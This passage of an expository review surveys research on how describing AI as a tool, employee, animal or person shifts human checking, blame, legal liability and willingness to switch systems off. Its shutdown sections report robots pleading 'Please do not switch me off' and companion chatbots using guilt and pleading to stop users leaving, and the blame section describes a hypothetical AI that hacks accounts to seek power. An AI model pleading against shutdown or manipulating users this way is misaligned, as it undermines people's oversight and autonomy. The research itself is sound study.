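P is the share of flagged passages that contained errors, and R is the share of all errors that the manager flagged. For example, if the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 8 of them correctly, P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53. Flagging everything would raise R but lower P, so it would not produce a high F1.

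The managers could also request a further review of the documents. Requesting one earned them money if they had missed more than half the errors and cost them money if they had caught most.

| | All 813 managers | Employer has no AI on its organizational chart | Employer has AI on its organizational chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, AI tool | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Change if AI employee | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
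| Change if human employee | +0.001 | −0.014 | +0.052 |
| Requested further review, AI tool | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Change if AI employee (percentage points) | +3 | −3 | +22 |

Across all managers, the label made almost no difference, but among those whose employers already listed AI agents on organizational charts, accuracy was about 16 percent lower when the drafts were attributed to an AI employee rather than an AI tool. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm whose researchers took part in the study, reports an 18 percent drop without mentioning that it applies only to this subgroup. Fortune (2026) also omitted this limit when it reported that managers found fewer errors in the AI employee's work.

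Managers in the subgroup checked less well, but they don't seem to have trusted the AI employee more, since they would have had little reason to request another review if they had thought its work was excellent. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles instead attributed the weaker checking to an attitude of "it's already not my job". The managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents. When a manager receives a budget from ALEX-3 instead of drafting it with a tool, they are reviewing someone else's work rather than their own.

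The requests for review may have been reasonable. The payment scheme rewarded managers who recognized that they had missed most of the errors, and those who had checked badly had more reason to ask for help. In a real company, though, the next reviewer might also assume that someone else had done the checking.

The subgroup result needs replication. About 23 percent of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey worked for employers with AI on their charts. If the share was similar among those who finished the experiment, the subgroup had only about 60 people per label. These employers also differed from others in size and industry, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. But they could not randomly assign managers to companies, so some other difference could still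 explain the result.

The labels also came with different background stories. The instructions told finance managers that they had recently started using the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established one. But the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not check Alex's work less accurately, so time on the team can't easily explain the whole result. To test whether the word "employee" weakens checking by itself, an experiment could give the tool and ALEX-3 the same history and name the manager as responsible for both.

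## Blame when an AI causes harm

Suppose the refund chatbot sends a customer's $400 to a stranger. The chatbot caused the loss, since the money would not have moved without it. That doesn't settle whether it deserves blame, because blaming it means judging that it did wrong and could have acted differently. Punishing it would be a further step, and it is unclear what would count as punishment for a chatbot. Someone still owes the customer $400, and it can't be the chatbot because it owns nothing.

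A portrayal can't change what the chatbot did, but it might change how much people think the chatbot contributed to the harm, how much they blame it and whether they want to punish it. Compensation depends on the law, so a portrayal can affect it only by influencing the people who write or apply the law, such as legislators and jurors. In experiments on AI, researchers usually ask participants about blame or "responsibility", which can mean causing harm, deserving blame or owing money. They rarely ask about punishing the system.

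People distinguish cause from blame when researchers ask about both. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that obeys a user's order to make money by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 for cause but 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame.

### The subject of the sentence

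A sentence about an accident can name the person who did it ("she toppled the candle") or leave that person out ("the candle toppled"). Linguists call the first kind agentive. *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) tested whether agentive sentences increase blame. In the first two studies, students read about a restaurant fire that began when Mrs. Smith's napkin touched a candle. In the third, people read about the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, when the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. They read either that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore".

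| Average judgment | Agentive wording | Non-agentive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: Mrs. Smith's blame (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Study 1: what she should pay toward $1,500 of damage | $935 | $689 |
| Study 2: what she should pay toward $1,500 of damage | $731 | $578 |
| Study 3: Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |

In the second study, participants also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The wording still changed the payment by $153, so it seems to affect compensation directly as well as through blame. In the third study, the wording also influenced participants who watched a video of the incident.

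Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect*, repeated the first two studies and got the same results in English. In Croatian, agentive wording had a smaller effect on blame and no detectable effect on payments. People's judgments can also influence their wording. According to *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people are more likely to use agentive verbs when they think an outcome was intentional. A journalist who writes "the chatbot gave away the money" may therefore already blame the chatbot.

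Mrs. Smith was the only person to blame in her story, but someone writing about AI can focus on either the system or its makers. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to the hospital and one died. In one version, the model "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the opening sentence was about the company that created the model.

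The average ratings were almost the same for the two versions. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 in the agentive version and 49 in the other. They rated the company's responsibility at 72 and 69. Petersen and Almor regard these averages as uninformative because many answers clustered at 0, 50 or 100. Using a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI, they found that agentive wording led those with little experience to assign more responsibility to the AI.

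They also report that agentive wording reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, although the average was slightly higher with that wording. Their model let the effect of wording vary with experience, so the reported effect applies at one level of experience rather than to the whole group. It is therefore weak evidence that wording protects companies. The two versions also differed in content as well as grammar. The agentive one said that the AI "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", while the other said the advice was based on the company's data.

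Other experiments found little effect. Hou and colleagues studied many more people and found that humanlike wording had no sizable effect on how readers ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an AI adviser that gave bad medical advice. Describing the adviser in humanlike rather than mechanical terms made no significant difference to blame.

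### An AI as the artist

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made by a machine learning algorithm, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image. The programmer Robbie Barrat, whose published code Obvious seems to have adapted, received nothing. Obvious and Christie's told the public that an artificial intelligence had created the picture.

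Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether such descriptions change who gets the credit. Participants read about a similar picture, with the AI described either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for violating copyright. Participants rated how responsible the AI was, along with four human parties:

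- the artist, who trained the algorithm
- the curator, who selected the picture
- the technologist, who created the learning algorithm
- the crowd, whose work supplied the training images

They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

Participants held the AI more responsible when it was described as an artist rather than a tool. They also assigned less responsibility and less of the money to the human artist, and more of both to the technologist. Their judgments of the curator and the crowd did not clearly change. With either description, participants held the human artist more accountable than the other humans.

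The humanlike description moved responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built its algorithm. This is the opposite of what people who worry about such descriptions usually fear, which is that they let developers escape blame. If the machine did the creative work, it makes sense to credit whoever made the machine possible. But as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the humanlike description also gave the AI a more independent role in making the picture, so participants may have been responding to a different account of who did the work rather than to the humanlike language.

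### Perceived mind and blame

The mind survey linked agency with deserving punishment, which suggests that people will blame an AI more if they see more mind in it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this by giving AI systems human traits. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had censored important news or given high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

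Participants in the first experiment rated each party's fault from 1 to 7. Those in the second divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties.

| | With a personality | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AI, separate rating | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| Programmer, separate rating | 6.13 | 5.78 |
| Company, separate rating | 6.04 | 5.63 |
| AI, share of 100% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Programmer, share of 100% | 25.4% | 22.5% |
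| Company, share of 100% | 23.2% | 29.5% |

Participants in both experiments blamed the AI more when it had a personality, but they blamed the company less only when the shares of blame had to total 100 percent. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company and the programmer slightly more, but not significantly. A fixed total forces a trade-off, because anyone who gives the AI four more points has to take them from someone else. The results for shares were also fragile. They were significant in one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, but would have missed the usual threshold in standard two-tailed tests.

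A second team, Mello et al., reports a similar pattern in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. They had 430 people read about the good and bad actions of a home assistant, and humanlike descriptions increased blame of the assistant. People who held the AI more responsible held the company less responsible, with a strong correlation of −0.68, but this doesn't show that the humanlike descriptions reduced the company's blame. The correlation compares participants with one another, and someone who thinks that software can't be responsible for anything will put more responsibility on the company, however the company describes its product.

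People can blame an AI without thinking it has a mind. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people firmly regarded AI assistants as tools but still thought the assistants shared responsibility with their users. The prediction that people will place little blame on a tool is therefore too simple, at least for tools that give advice.

Seeming human doesn't always increase blame, either. People blamed the talking car Iris less for a crash than they blamed a plain self-driving car. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that applies to minor errors, and its two experiments generally supported it. Because people expect humans to make mistakes, a small error by a humanlike chatbot seems normal, and users are less likely to look for its cause. A customer who treats a wrong refund as an ordinary mistake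 may never ask whether the company tested the chatbot, so the humanlike portrayal could protect the company without shifting any blame to the AI.

### The freedom to do otherwise

In the hacking story, the AI followed an order. Carro and Lagnado compared this with two versions in which the AI had more independence. In one, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. In the other, the AI decided by itself to seek power and stole the money to get it. About 160 people each read one of the three versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

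| | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

People blamed the AI about 26 points more when it chose the method, but blame did not rise further when it also chose the goal. These results show what a company could gain by persuading the public that its system had acted on its own. But the facts of the case differed between versions, so we can't infer how blame changes when two people describe the same event differently.

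In a follow-up experiment with the roles swapped, an AI told a person to hack bank accounts and the person obeyed. Participants blamed the person (87) far more than the AI (57). They had blamed the AI much less than this person for obeying the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse.

Two more experiments bear on whether people blame users less when other parties are involved. In one, adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's blame but hardly changed the AI's. In the other, the AI was split into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when there was a single AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming another party more didn't require blaming the user less. But the two figures come from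 separately recruited groups, which may have differed in other ways.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied cases in which nobody knows who made the mistake. In four experiments with 1,801 people, a two-member team at a bank mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the first human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being that human.

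In the second experiment, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for the effect. In the fourth experiment, which had 601 participants, perceived mind did not account for it. Participants rated the AI's mental capacities at about 3.6 out of 7 and a human partner's at 4.6 to 5.0. But among participants with the same kind of partner, how much mind they saw in it was not significantly related to how they divided responsibility. The mind measure combined moral judgment, empathy, memory and planning, so it couldn't separate agency from experience. The experiments also compared an AI with a human, rather than two portrayals of the same AI.

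Autonomy in these studies resembles what Haslam calls agency, a will of one's own, more than the planning and self-control that the mind survey measured. People may therefore place little blame on an AI that plans very well but only carries out orders. If so, calling an AI autonomous should shift more blame onto it than calling it intelligent.

### Jurors who can't blame the AI

An AI can't be a defendant in an American court, so a jury that thinks an AI was at fault has to decide what to do with the AI's share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues simulated this decision with 199 Americans in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). Each participant judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Among participants who passed the comprehension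 checks, 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

Participants who saw more agency or experience in AI blamed the AI at most slightly more (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero). However, they were asked about agency and experience in the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases.

The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants who had divided the fault the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript responded in different ways.

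| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, following this formula:

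new share = 100 × s / (100 − a)

Here s is the party's first share and a is the AI's share, both in percent. The company's 40 percent becomes 100 × 40 / 85, or about 47 percent. Participant C raised the victim's and the user's shares by more than the formula gives and reduced the company's.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent), participants assigned the victim or the user more fault than before, as participants B and C did. In 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent), they assigned one or both more than a proportional increase would, as participant C did. No group redid the division while still able to blame the AI, so some of these changes may just have been second thoughts.

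Such changes can cost victims a lot. Comparative negligence deducts the victim's share of fault from the compensation, so if participant C's victim had suffered an injury worth $100,000, a rise in the victim's share from 10 to 25 percent would cost the victim $15,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then make any one of those parties pay all the compensation due, even if others were also at fault.

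The experiment did not vary how the AI was portrayed, but together with Joo's results it suggests a risk to victims. A humanlike portrayal could lead jurors to blame the AI, and they might then shift some of that blame to the victim when they learn that the AI can't bear it.

### Dogs, tigers and robots

The law has long dealt with creatures that cause harm but can't pay for it. Under the general American rules, someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, for the kinds of injury that make such animals dangerous. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to show that the keeper was careless, although many states have stricter laws for dog bites.

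The distinction between punishing an animal that causes harm and blaming its owner is ancient. In the Book of Exodus, the community must stone any ox that gores someone to death, but the owner is guilty only if the ox was known to gore and the owner had failed to restrain it.

In *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies how people relate to robots, argues that robots are better compared to animals than to humans. People have used animals for work, war and companionship because animals' abilities differ from human ones, and these animals have mostly supplemented human labor rather than replaced it. Animals also act on their own and surprise their owners, yet the law can make an owner pay for harm the animal causes without treating the animal as morally responsible. Darling thinks comparing robots to people makes it too easy to blame robots for people's decisions.

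Suppose a household robot bolts at a loud noise and breaks a visitor's wrist. If robots of its kind are familiar and usually safe, the law could treat it like a dog, and the owner's liability would depend on whether the owner knew that it startled easily. If nobody knows how such robots behave in a crowd, the law could treat it more like a tiger and make its keeper pay regardless of what the keeper knew.

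In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that comparing robots to animals is misleading about both legal liability and moral status. One important difference is that people design robots. A breeder can influence a dog's temperament, but a developer decides what a robot is for and how to test it, and can often change its software after the sale. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible for harm caused by their chatbots, even if they can't control every output, because they can monitor and partly control the chatbots after release. Copying the rules for dogs too closely could make a household pay for a defect that only the manufacturer could have fixed.

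Another difference is scale. A badly trained dog endangers the people near it, while a faulty update can reach every robot of the same model overnight. Darling's comparison could still work if the law sometimes treated the manufacturer as the keeper. But ordinary product liability would then already settle much of the question of who is liable, and the animal comparison would add little.

Darling argues for how people should assign responsibility rather than describing how they do. None of the experiments on blame described above portrayed the AI as an animal, so they can't show whether doing so would lead people to blame the owner. Research on how people judge animals and dehumanized offenders has produced conflicting results, so it remains unclear how much people would blame the AI itself.

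### The language of laws and bills

Legislators also portray AI when they write laws about it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to phrases such as "AI makes a decision" because they blur the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. People choose the training data, the system's objectives and the score that counts as a pass. The commentary therefore recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems and reserving "decide" for people and institutions. A law could specify which contractor runs the face-matching software, who developed it and what thresholds it uses, instead of stating that "AI verifies identity".

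*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry, that companies could avoid blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". In experiments, humanlike descriptions can increase blame of the AI, but there is little good evidence that they reduce blame of the company. In the art study, participants held the algorithm's developer more responsible when the AI was described as humanlike.

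A law that specifies who must test and monitor an AI system is easier to enforce, whatever readers believe about the system's mind, so the case for precise drafting does not depend on these experiments. Brookings notes that many state laws already include such requirements.

Some states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with laws or bills declaring that AI systems can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status.

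| Status at the end of June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Enacted | Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) |
| Passed by one chamber | Oklahoma (House of Representatives, 94 to 2, in March 2026) |
| Pending | Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri |

Supporters of laws that deny AI personhood often describe AI as a machine. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, calls AI a man-made tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical because research on AI cognition continues. That objection concerns what AI systems may turn out to be, and a legislature could leave the question of consciousness open while still requiring people to pay for the harm that AI causes.

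Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill would also require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety in design. *Ohio House Bill HB469*, a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, adds that a system's owners or users would be responsible for harm it causes. In spring 2026, the bill was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

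The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI the legal status of a human, but it defines AI partly as software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", which is the kind of language that Brookings criticizes.

If an AI cannot be held liable, lawmakers must still decide which people should pay. Ohio's bill, according to LegiPlex's summary, would place liability first on owners and users. Nguyen and colleagues describe two other approaches. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination cases in which automated technology materially influenced an important decision, and divides liability between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026, so an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless.

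## Willingness to switch a system off

Research on "switching off" AI tends to group together three acts that differ in who decides and what is at stake. An employee might switch off the refund chatbot for the night because a manager asked, and can turn it back on in the morning. The company might retire the chatbot and move its customers to a newer model. This is usually permanent, and customers who had grown fond of the old one have no say. Or a regulator might order the company to halt the chatbot because it was sending money to criminals, which raises the question of whether an authority should be able to stop a dangerous system against its owner's wishes.

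How people feel about switching off a machine themselves may not predict whether they want regulators to have that power. A person can feel guilty about pressing an off switch and still want regulators to have one, or happily unplug any machine but object when the government unplugs one that belongs to a business. Most experiments study people switching a machine off themselves, and most of those used robots that a researcher secretly controlled.

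### Robots that beg to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. As their partner, the robot gave some participants good color suggestions and others poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking kindly whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

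Before the game, participants read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot immediately began to beg. Participants had to turn a dial, and the robot's speech slowed down as they turned it. The table shows the average number of seconds from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

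| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They were slower to do so when the robot was more intelligent and when it was more agreeable, although the effect of intelligence was barely significant. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and times varied so much with the intelligent, agreeable robot that a few very slow participants could account for most of the difference.

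Bartneck and colleagues interpreted hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. They didn't ask participants how alive it seemed, so the delay could also reflect regret at losing a good partner. Good suggestions are evidence of agency and a kind manner of warmth, but neither shows that a robot can feel. The result is therefore closer to the mind survey's finding that people want to save characters with agency from destruction, as well as those with experience. Because the robot begged in every version, the experiment can't show what difference begging makes.

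In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether a robot begged to stay on and let people choose whether to switch it off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot NAO, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The social version of the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while the functional version recorded each answer and moved on. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they wanted to. For half of them, the robot cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

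Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the robot had been social or functional made no significant difference. These two styles resemble the quasi-person and mechanistic portrayals, so the model predicts more reluctance to switch off the social robot. With only 14 people leaving the robot on, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of style, but the one-sentence frightened plea had a far larger effect than ten minutes of friendly conversation.

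The plea is also a much stronger portrayal than a name or a role, because the robot says outright that it is afraid. The robot expresses a wish as well as a fear, so it seems to have both a will of its own, which Haslam calls agency, and a capacity to feel. The experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

### A toy insect called Frank

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015) reports the experiment closest to an animal portrayal. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that resembles an insect, with a mallet rather than switch it off. Darling later argued in *The New Breed* for comparing robots to animals.

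The researchers varied whether the toy moved while participants watched it and what participants read about it. Some read that the toy was named Frank, that his favorite color was red, and that he was friendly but easily distracted, liked to play and run around, and had been excited since playing with some other bugs. Others read that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then told the first group to strike "Frank" and everyone else to strike "the object".

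| What participants read and saw | Average hesitation in seconds |
|---|---|
| Story about Frank | 5.4 |
| Story about the object | 6.1 |
| No story | 3.5 |
| Either story, toy still | 6.5 |
| No story, toy still | 2.6 |
| Either story, toy moving | 5.1 |
| No story, toy moving | 4.4 |

Each story increased hesitation, but the increases were significant only in one-tailed tests. The evidence is better for the toy that stayed still, where the difference between story and no story remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Movement had no overall effect. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the toy's insect-like movements, or that it behaved more simply than the stories had led them to expect.

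Frank only partly fits the animalistic framing. His story gives him drives, feelings and a short attention span, but also a favorite color, and he sounds more like a pet or a small child than a creature without morality. The story about the object mentions no feelings and worked about as well, so it may have been enough for participants to read that the toy had a past. All the toys looked like insects, and no story presented the toy as a humanlike companion or explained how it worked, so the experiment can't show how people would treat an animal compared with an appliance or a quasi-person. Hitting something with a mallet is also much more violent than switching it off.

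### Sympathy, surprise, politeness and obedience

The usual explanation for reluctance to switch a robot off is that people perceive that it can feel, then empathize with it, and then conclude that how they treat it matters for its own sake. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) supports part of this explanation, reporting that people give more moral consideration to an AI described as sentient. But people could also hesitate because the robot surprised them, because refusing a request seems rude, or because they are waiting to see what the experimenter wants.

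Darling's team has the best evidence for empathy. Participants who scored above the median on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for an average of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the rest. Among people who saw the toy stay still, empathic concern correlated with hesitation when they had read a story (0.37) but not when they hadn't (−0.12). Fear of breaking something valuable would have given compassionate people no particular reason to wait longer. In an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling described a "huge effect" of Frank's name and backstory on people with high empathy. But the published analysis combined Frank's story with the one about the object, and a correlation of 0.37 is moderate.

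In the NAO experiment, surprise may explain the hesitation better than sympathy. Among people who switched the robot off despite its plea, those who had met the functional robot took 14.4 seconds and those who had met the social one took 6.2. Without a plea, both groups took about 5 seconds. Sympathy should have made people hesitate longer with the social robot, because participants liked it more and felt more stress after the decision. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had only been recording answers confused people, who then needed time to make sense of it.

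However, the switch-off times exclude everyone who left the robot on. If the social robot's most sympathetic partners were among them, the remaining participants would be quicker to switch it off. The reasons participants gave for leaving the robot on also point to sympathy. Eight of the 14 said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will, while only one mentioned surprise. Pity may therefore lead some people to leave a robot on, even if surprise is what makes them hesitate at first.

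Politeness is hard to rule out as a reason people hesitate to switch a robot off. People often follow social rules with machines that they know to be machines, and someone who hears "please don't" may comply out of habit without believing that anything is suffering. Bartneck and colleagues similarly thought that participants were returning a favor to a robot that had helped them. An experiment could separate politeness from the belief that the robot has feelings by having it make a polite request that mentions no fear, such as asking to stay on until it has saved a file. If that worked as well as a frightened plea, politeness could explain the reluctance without that belief.

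People's tendency to obey should make them more likely to switch a robot off when an experimenter tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which every participant, when urged by an experimenter, gave a robot what they believed was the strongest electric shock available. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary to guide the robot NAO through a task and then switch it off. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

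| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Did the robot plead? | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off now | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | No | 1 of 42 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Yes | 13 of 43 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish | Yes | 35 of 106 |

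About a third of Őrsi's participants disobeyed, close to the share who left the robot on when they had a free choice, so obedience can't have been very strong in that experiment. The iCat participants may have been more obedient because they got the order just before the plea, while Őrsi's participants got theirs before the task began. But the experiments also differ in their robots, countries and decades.

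Őrsi and colleagues also found that people who reported more tension about the request were more likely to leave the robot on. This doesn't clearly support the surprise explanation, because the tension scale asked about being unsure whether to switch the robot off as well as about being surprised. Anyone torn over the decision would score high, whatever the reason. Making participants the robot's supervisor instead of its equal didn't significantly change how many left it on, although supervisors refused the plea faster and gave in to it more slowly.

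Feeling bad about switching a robot off doesn't always change what people do. In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people to imagine that a manufacturer had told them to reset their home robot because of a defect, which might cause only minor errors or might endanger the household. The reset would erase the robot's memories, and the robot pleaded with its owner by recalling their time together. Each participant saw one of six faces, ranging from fully human to clearly robotic, then rated from 0 to 10 whether they would reset the robot and how uncomfortable it would make them.

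More empathetic people expected more discomfort but were no less willing to reset the robot. The last step of the proposed chain therefore did not hold, at least when the robot may be dangerous. People who generally attribute minds to nonhuman things, such as cows, computers and the ocean, were less willing to reset it, by about a third of a point for each point on a ten-point scale. The robot's face did not significantly affect the decision. However, a photograph is a weaker portrayal than a plea, and all the participants read the same plea.

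A robot that seems more alive isn't necessarily more upsetting to switch off. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm leaned over as if interested, then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For half of them, the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed. For the rest, the arm slowly folded in on itself first. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the arm collapse described it in negative terms, mostly likening it to dying, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw it fold, even though the folding arm seemed more animate and more intelligent. How troubled people feel may depend less on what a machine seems to be than on whether switching it off seems like killing it or putting it to sleep. However, the experiment measured how students interpreted the shutdown, not whether they were willing to carry it out.

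None of these experiments measured how much pain or fear participants thought the robot could feel and checked whether that belief explained their decision. The first step of the explanation, that people empathize with a robot because they think it can feel, is therefore mostly an inference.

### Ending a chat and losing a model

Chatbots can make even ending a conversation difficult, though this is a smaller act than switching a system off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell message. The chatbot's reply could pressure them to stay, and the screen showed a button for ending the conversation. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), the research covered six tactics, including pleading, ignoring the farewell and pretending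 to grab the user by the arm. All six kept people talking longer than a reply without such tactics, and five of the six companies studied used them.

Staying longer is not good evidence of concern for the chatbot. Some participants felt guilty, but others felt angry or disturbed, and people may also have stayed to find out what the chatbot would say next, which the researchers asked about. Nobody in the experiment had to delete the chatbot, and a user who closes a chat can reopen it a minute later.

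On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

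In about 27 percent of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13 percent they said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. They did both in 6 percent of posts and neither in about two thirds. Many users objected to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found that users were more likely to speak of rights in posts that described the change as forced on them. The two measures overlap, however, because complaining that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

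The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign to save a model are likely to be unusually attached to it. Similar reactions appeared in Japanese. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning." When OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o from its API, the service that lets other software use its models, users called the newer models "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). These words closely match Haslam's mechanistic dehumanization. But the users had months of experience with GPT-4o, and nobody had randomly assigned them a description of it, so their grief can't show what effect a portrayal has.

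People's responses also depend on what they think they have lost. Lai describes research by Banks on the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Some users who thought of their companion as a personality tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as inseparable from the app mourned a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions on five companion forums, likewise found that users' emotions depended on whether they saw the companion as separate from the underlying technology, who had ended the relationship, and whether the loss seemed final.

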